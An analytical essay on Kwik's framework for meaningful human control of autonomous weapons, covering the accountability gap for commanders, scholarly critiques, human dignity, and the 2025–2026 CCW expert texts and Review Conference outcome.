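The presence of an Operator would also affect who is to blame. In a note, Kwik says that accountability is generally unproblematic with linked control, because the Operator directly causes the weapon's final decision. This is too quick by his own standards. An Operator who has two seconds and a poor camera image may be the last person involved without having had any real control. Still, the accountability gap is most serious where there is no Operator. Kwik's account of the argument can be set out in steps:

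1. A person is justly accountable for unlawful harm only if they had the required state of mind, such as knowledge or intent, and also caused the harm.
2. The programmer may have known how the weapon could fail, but acted too long before the attack to count as its cause.
3. The commander was closer to the attack, but did not foresee the malfunction, and the weapon selected the target.
4. Nobody else combines the required state of mind with causation.
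5. Therefore, nobody is justly accountable.

Kwik rejects the third step and calls his framework "an elegant solution". Awareness and prediction establish the mental element, because a commander who has studied the weapon and its surroundings cannot plead ignorance. Weapon choice and context control establish causation, because a commander who picks a weapon badly suited to the area, or omits limits that a reasonable officer would have set, has caused the violation even though the weapon selected the target.

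The argument about causation is convincing. Someone who lays a mine causes the explosion, even though another person's footstep sets it off. Laugrand reports that the book builds on this idea by treating the human decision to activate the weapon in particular circumstances as the *actus reus*, the physical act that a crime requires. The weapon's subsequent behavior on the battlefield is a consequence of that act.

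The mental element is more difficult. Kwik writes that accountability "follows naturally" if the commander has properly implemented all the earlier facets. This reply works well for his example of a commander who knows everything relevant and still makes a reckless decision. But a commander who also chose and limited the weapon carefully would normally harm civilians only through something unforeseen, and so would cause the harm without guilty knowledge. A commander who skipped the awareness step would also lack that knowledge, but would be more to blame for lacking it. The original argument was about commanders who lack this knowledge, but Kwik assumes they have it.

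### When the commander did not know

Laugrand reports that the book makes a narrower claim. Kwik sorts cases by *mens rea*, the state of mind a crime requires, and finds the serious difficulty in the middle of the scale, where a person takes a risk without intending harm or being sure of it. The complexity of AI can make it difficult or impossible to assess what that risk is and how large it is. Kwik calls such risks "generic" or "unknown". The examples below apply his categories to Wood's anti-tank weapon and use the two terms in their ordinary sense.

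| State of mind | Example | Is liability difficult to establish? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The commander sends the weapon to kill farmers | No |
| Knowledge | The commander is sure it will hit tractors and launches anyway | No |
| Taking a generic risk | The commander knows only that such software sometimes fails | Yes |
| Taking an unknown risk | The commander has no idea that it confuses tractors with tanks | Yes |
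| Negligence | The commander should have read the test report that describes the fault | No |

Every commander knows that software sometimes fails, and this generic risk creates a dilemma for a court. If that knowledge were enough for recklessness, any launch that went wrong could be a crime, but if it is not enough, a commander may not count as reckless until someone identifies the specific fault.

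A court deciding whether a commander was negligent can consider what a reasonable commander would have known, but proving negligence does not always prove a war crime. Crootof (2016), in *War torts*, explains that international law and most domestic legal systems require war crimes to be "willful", meaning that the accused acted intentionally or recklessly. A careless commander may therefore face discipline or a lesser charge without being guilty of a war crime. The book's finding that negligence poses few problems thus closes less of the gap than it appears to.

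Kwik accepts that some gaps are justified. A legal system could always close them through strict liability, which punishes people regardless of what they knew or intended, but he agrees with those who consider this fundamentally unfair. Crootof expects autonomous weapons to commit serious violations without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, and she also thinks nobody should be criminally liable in those cases. She proposes making states answerable for the harm instead.

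The idea is sound for genuine accidents, but rightly acquitting the commander can leave a fault unaddressed. In the case of the wrongly certified weapon, the people who wrote or approved the certificate may be at fault even though the commander is innocent. The 2022 article mentions accountability for the wider organisation but does not discuss it further. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes that mistakes in targeting will always leave accountability gaps. If she is right, a court or legislature should check whether a gap is avoidable before accepting it as justified.

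"Manufactured ignorance", as Kwik calls it, is much harder to excuse. Laugrand describes commanders who, for operational or practical reasons, choose not to learn more about a weapon's risks, for instance by analysing earlier attacks. Kwik's *I Plead Ignorance* (2026) models how a user's state of mind changes after notice of an incident, depending on whether they pursue an inquiry. He argues that a user can remain ignorant even after a previous case of civilian casualties.

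Suppose the anti-tank weapon destroys a tractor and kills the driver. If the commander investigates and finds the fault, using the weapon near farms again would be at least reckless. If the commander doesn't investigate, then as far as they know the cause could have been jamming, a damaged sensor or bad luck, and the next launch still involves only a generic risk. Investigating the death therefore exposes the commander to prosecution more than ignoring it does, although ignoring it may breach the duties of precaution and constant care in Article 57.

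Kwik calls this a perverse incentive structure, and it undermines the last step of his framework, assessment after an attack. That assessment is supposed to improve the commander's awareness before the next attack, but a prosecutor would need to prove the same awareness. One remedy would be to make failure to investigate a known incident a separate offence. The offence would have to depend on what the commander knew about the incident and could feasibly have found out, or it would become one of strict liability, which Kwik rejects.

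## How has the framework been used and criticised?

The first criticism came from two referees, whose comments the journal published with *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. Both reviewed the first draft, so some of what they criticised may not be in the final article.

One referee called the draft excellent and the framework "useful and partly innovative", but thought Kwik might underestimate how opaque AI is. The referee also said that Kwik identifies the few real controversies in the debate but is "very reluctant to express an opinion" on them. This is a bigger weakness than the referee suggested. Almost everyone agrees that a commander should understand the weapon, so commanders need help mainly with questions that experts dispute, such as whether an Operator must be able to intervene.

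The other referee thought Kwik mostly summarised existing proposals and that only the synthesis was new. This referee also found no thesis in the introduction and said the central diagram was "messy" and made the problem harder to understand. The criticism about novelty is fair for the individual facets, since Kwik merged others' proposals. But his framework also sets out what a commander should do first and which requirements depend on which, and the lists he merged do not.

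### Who has used it

Kwik has made the fullest use of the framework. Laugrand reports that Kwik's 2024 book sets out the five facets near the beginning and refers back to them throughout to connect the commander, the weapon, its surroundings and criminal liability. The book covers only weapons that use "(partial) data-driven AI models", meaning software that has learned at least some of its behaviour from data. This would exclude an older missile defence system that follows hand-written rules, even if it picks its own targets. The facets don't depend on machine learning, though, so a commander could apply them to the older system too.

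Laugrand considers the attention to the operational environment one of the book's great strengths, because legal scholars too often neglect it. But he thinks the technical detail pushes the legal analysis into the background, and that Kwik sometimes skims the rules or reduces them to a few references. Since Laugrand also describes a central chapter on five targeting rules, he presumably means that the analysis lacks depth. He adds that readers need prior knowledge of IHL, AI or military technology. That is awkward for a framework aimed at commanders, although the book ends with a practical guide for them.

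Other researchers have mainly cited the 2022 article for its diagnosis. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, cite Kwik for the concern that MHC is too ambiguous to be a good tool for policy or law. Both work at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. For the content of human control they turn to six dimensions from a NATO research team:

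- freedom to choose among the available courses of action
- ability to influence the system's behaviour, in real time or in advance
- enough time to decide and act
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system
- ability to predict what the system will do

Most of NATO's list also appears in Kwik's framework. The two kinds of understanding belong to awareness, influence in advance is context control, and freedom of choice includes the choice to reject the weapon. NATO's list leaves out accountability and has a separate entry for time, which Kwik mentions only as something an Operator needs. The overlap gives some support to Kwik's hypothesis that accounts of MHC share the same core, but the support is limited because everyone involved was drawing on the same debate. It also means that a defence laboratory can get most of the framework's content without using the framework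 itself.

The NATO team treats each dimension as a matter of degree. This is more realistic than a list of requirements, because commanders nearly always understand a weapon only partly. But neither approach establishes how much of each dimension is enough for meaningful control.

In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025), Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft University of Technology, seeks an approach that works for any autonomous system, including cars and surgical robots. He thinks Kwik's framework has useful elements but is too specific to weapons to transfer easily. He also objects that it focuses on the Operator and leaves out other people who influence the weapon.

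He misidentifies Kwik's central figure, who is the Deployer. He may have made this mistake because he studies cars, where the driver both decides to switch on the automation and supervises it. But his broader point is right, because designers, trainers and regulators have no place of their own in Kwik's cycle.

Neither paper is intended as a test of the facets. An experiment could give two groups of officers the same planned attacks and test reports, let only one group use the framework, and compare how often each group rejects an unsuitable weapon. Unlike citations, the results would show whether the framework is "practicable", as its title describes it.

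### Control before the commander gets the weapon

Lena Trabucco, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, imagines a drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that they will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. It asks its operators for permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left, and with one second left the drone fires anyway, killing six noncombatants. Trabucco expects the public to ask whether the operator had meaningful control, but thinks this is the wrong question. She would also ask about the people who designed the drone and the campaign planner who authorised it to strike in remote areas.

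She directs her argument at Article 36's 2013 requirements and does not mention Kwik, whose framework already addresses part of her criticism. She complains that operational planning gets too little attention, especially the decision whether to use an autonomous weapon in a particular environment. Kwik's framework covers that decision in its weaponeering step. In her example, Kwik would ask why the Deployer allowed the drone to fire without approval at a vehicle that could reach houses within seconds.

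The framework is less useful for design decisions. Trabucco points out that an operator may react differently to a display showing a 95% probability that the target is hostile than to one showing a 5% probability that it is not. The commander probably did not choose the display. Boardman and McNeish list other early decisions that affect control, including the choice of training data and the requirements that armed forces set when they acquire a system. The programme for a SIPRI event at the UN talks, published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), describes procurement as the phase in which armed forces specify how people and the weapon will interact. If the buyer doesn't ask for an adjustable time limit, the commander may be unable to set one.

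Kwik deliberately limited the framework to operations because, according to Laugrand, he thinks commanders in the field are close enough to the battlefield to exercise sufficient control. Kwik doesn't deny that earlier stages matter, and the book has a term, "Providing Entity", apparently for whoever supplies the weapon.

This is a reasonable division of labour for a commander's manual. It also avoids a difficulty in Trabucco's argument, since she asks, but doesn't answer, whether developers themselves have meaningful control. Kwik's account of awareness suggests that they usually don't, because they can't know where, when or against whom someone will use the weapon. It seems better to say that developers make control possible and commanders exercise it. A state that adopted only Kwik's framework would still need separate rules for developers and buyers, or its commanders would be answerable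 for limits that nobody had built in.

### Human dignity

Kwik left human dignity out of the framework, while Amoroso and Tamburrini give it a much larger role. In Calvert's summary of their position, the human must be a fail-safe, someone to hold accountable, and a "moral agency enactor". The last role means, roughly, that a person, not a machine, should make the decisions that take human lives.

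Suppose a weapon reliably recognises enemy soldiers, and a commander uses it for one hour over a stretch of desert that contains nobody else. The commander understands the weapon, has good reasons for choosing it and has set tight limits. There would be little to criticise under Kwik's framework, but someone who cares about dignity would still object because no person decided to kill any particular soldier.

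Kwik is right that dignity, unlike setting a time limit, is not something a commander can do. But the reason for wanting control affects which controls are necessary. Tight limits before launch may be enough if the only aim is to comply with IHL. Having a person make each decision to kill also requires somebody to approve each strike on a person, which usually requires a live link. By leaving out dignity, Kwik therefore left out one of the main arguments for linked control, the sub-facet on which he found no agreement.

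One difficulty with the dignity argument is that an artillery crew may also kill soldiers it never sees or chooses individually, and few people think this alone makes artillery unacceptable. Armed forces could partly meet the dignity objection by using autonomous weapons only against objects, which Kwik's framework allows as a limit on target types, but an attack on an object such as a tank could still kill its crew.

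Amoroso and Tamburrini also suggest a way around the deadlock over linked control. They propose if-then rules that select the human role according to the mission, the place and how the weapon works. Calvert describes three of their policies: "boxed autonomy", in which a person confines the weapon to set limits; "supervised autonomy", in which people monitor it throughout and intervene when necessary; and "denied autonomy", in which a person controls every critical event. The rules might allow boxed autonomy for intercepting missiles at sea but require a person to approve every strike in a town. Kwik could add such rules to his framework without changing its structure.

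### Does control defeat the purpose of autonomy?

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, object to MHC itself. They find it paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then restrict their autonomy to satisfy a demand for control. An enemy can jam the link an Operator depends on, and waiting for a human loses the speed that made the machine attractive. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, modelled on mission command, in which a superior sets the purpose and limits and subordinates decide how to achieve the result. The machine would act on its own within the commander's intent.

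Hepworth and colleagues' objection depends on how they define control. They describe MHC as a supervisory relationship in which a human operator has "direct oversight and intervention over a system's actions". This resembles only one part of Kwik's framework, linked control, which is disputed. A commander who studies the weapon, confines it to an area for an hour and then loses contact has exercised most of the control Kwik describes. Much of what Hepworth and colleagues call command falls under Kwik's context control.

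The two proposals differ more over how freely the machine may interpret its orders. Mission command works between people because a lieutenant can work out what the colonel would have wanted when the plan fails. Hepworth and colleagues themselves reproduce an assessment that the principle of mutual trust does not apply to machines, and that shared understanding applies only in some contexts. A commander can easily check coordinates and a time limit before launch, but not how a weapon will interpret "secure the bridge". The more a commander relies on such interpretation, the harder the attack is to predict. Kwik's framework would therefore treat the freedom to interpret orders as a reason for caution.

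### The UN experts' text

The CCW's group of governmental experts worked from 2024 to 2026 on elements of a possible agreement. Its draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), covers much of the same ground as Kwik's framework. The table compares the two.

| Kwik's framework | The December 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Awareness | Testing, guidance and training, so that commanders and operators understand what the weapon can and cannot do |
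| Weaponeering | No use of a weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires |
| Context control | Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements |
| Linked control | Timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon disables or destroys itself |
| Predictability | Those responsible can adequately anticipate the effects |
| Accountability | A responsible chain of command and individual accountability |
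| Assessment | Internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents |

The words "and/or" avoid the dispute over linked control, because a self-destruct timer, which needs no Operator, would be enough. The draft also includes some things that Kwik's framework does not, such as legal reviews and measures against biased data. It contains less about knowing the area, presumably because the rule of precautions already covers that.

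The table shows a draft under negotiation, not the final report, which states adopted on 4 September 2026 after repeated revisions. During the last week, the draft still included assurances that only a human could change the weapon's targets and mission parameters, and an ability to deactivate it. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep both. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the chair summarised the result. He listed a requirement of control and human judgment, measures to implement it, steps to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report does not fully reflect the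 progress made in the talks, but is a sufficient basis for negotiations.

The experts also changed the wording and order of the central phrase, from "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the December draft to "control and human judgment" by the final week. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate, records Israel saying that the old wording could suggest continuous human control over the weapon's operation. Human Rights Watch wanted "human" attached to both nouns.

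Kwik's framework helps to explain why control does not always involve a human acting in the moment. A geographical boundary can restrain a weapon while nobody is watching, but it is a form of human control only if a person who understood the weapon and the area chose it.

In the same debate, the ICRC said that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of each attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. This counts against Kwik's reading of the ICRC's 2019 statement as support for a legal duty to keep a live link. Singapore objected to wording that seemed to require human control throughout the operation, arguing that such control contradicted the notion of autonomy and was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds.

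States also disagreed about whether the listed measures were compulsory. The ICRC considered all of them necessary, though the details would vary from case to case, while Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. According to a UN transcript, Turkey stated for the record shortly before the group adopted the report that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Kwik calls his facets requirements, but states may accept similar items without accepting them as duties.

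The final report's definition creates a new difficulty for the framework. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari explains that the definition covers weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required functional integration. In a network, one sensor might find a target, a program elsewhere might confirm it, and any of several launchers might fire. Sari concludes that it may be impossible to say in advance which combination counts as the weapon system. Kwik's diagram shows one weapon in one environment. A Deployer who doesn't know which components will take part can hardly have the technical awareness the framework requires.

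These similarities don't show that Kwik influenced the text. The chair described the working draft as a synthesis of states' proposals and the group's earlier work. Kwik had also built his facets partly from states' statements, so the two would resemble each other even without any direct influence.

### The November 2026 conference

The experts' report went to the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Austria had called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol, arguing that more deliberation would not resolve the outstanding issues. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, the ICRC urged states to act without delay so that people keep meaningful control when weapons apply force.

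The ICRC and Austria did not get what they wanted from the conference. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) attributes the watered-down agreement to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. States agreed to hold more talks but left open whether future measures will be binding.

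Kwik called turning meaningful human control into a concrete framework "a paramount first step" for the international community. By September 2026, states had agreed on a substantial set of elements, but in November they still could not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, so vague terminology was only part of what had held them back.
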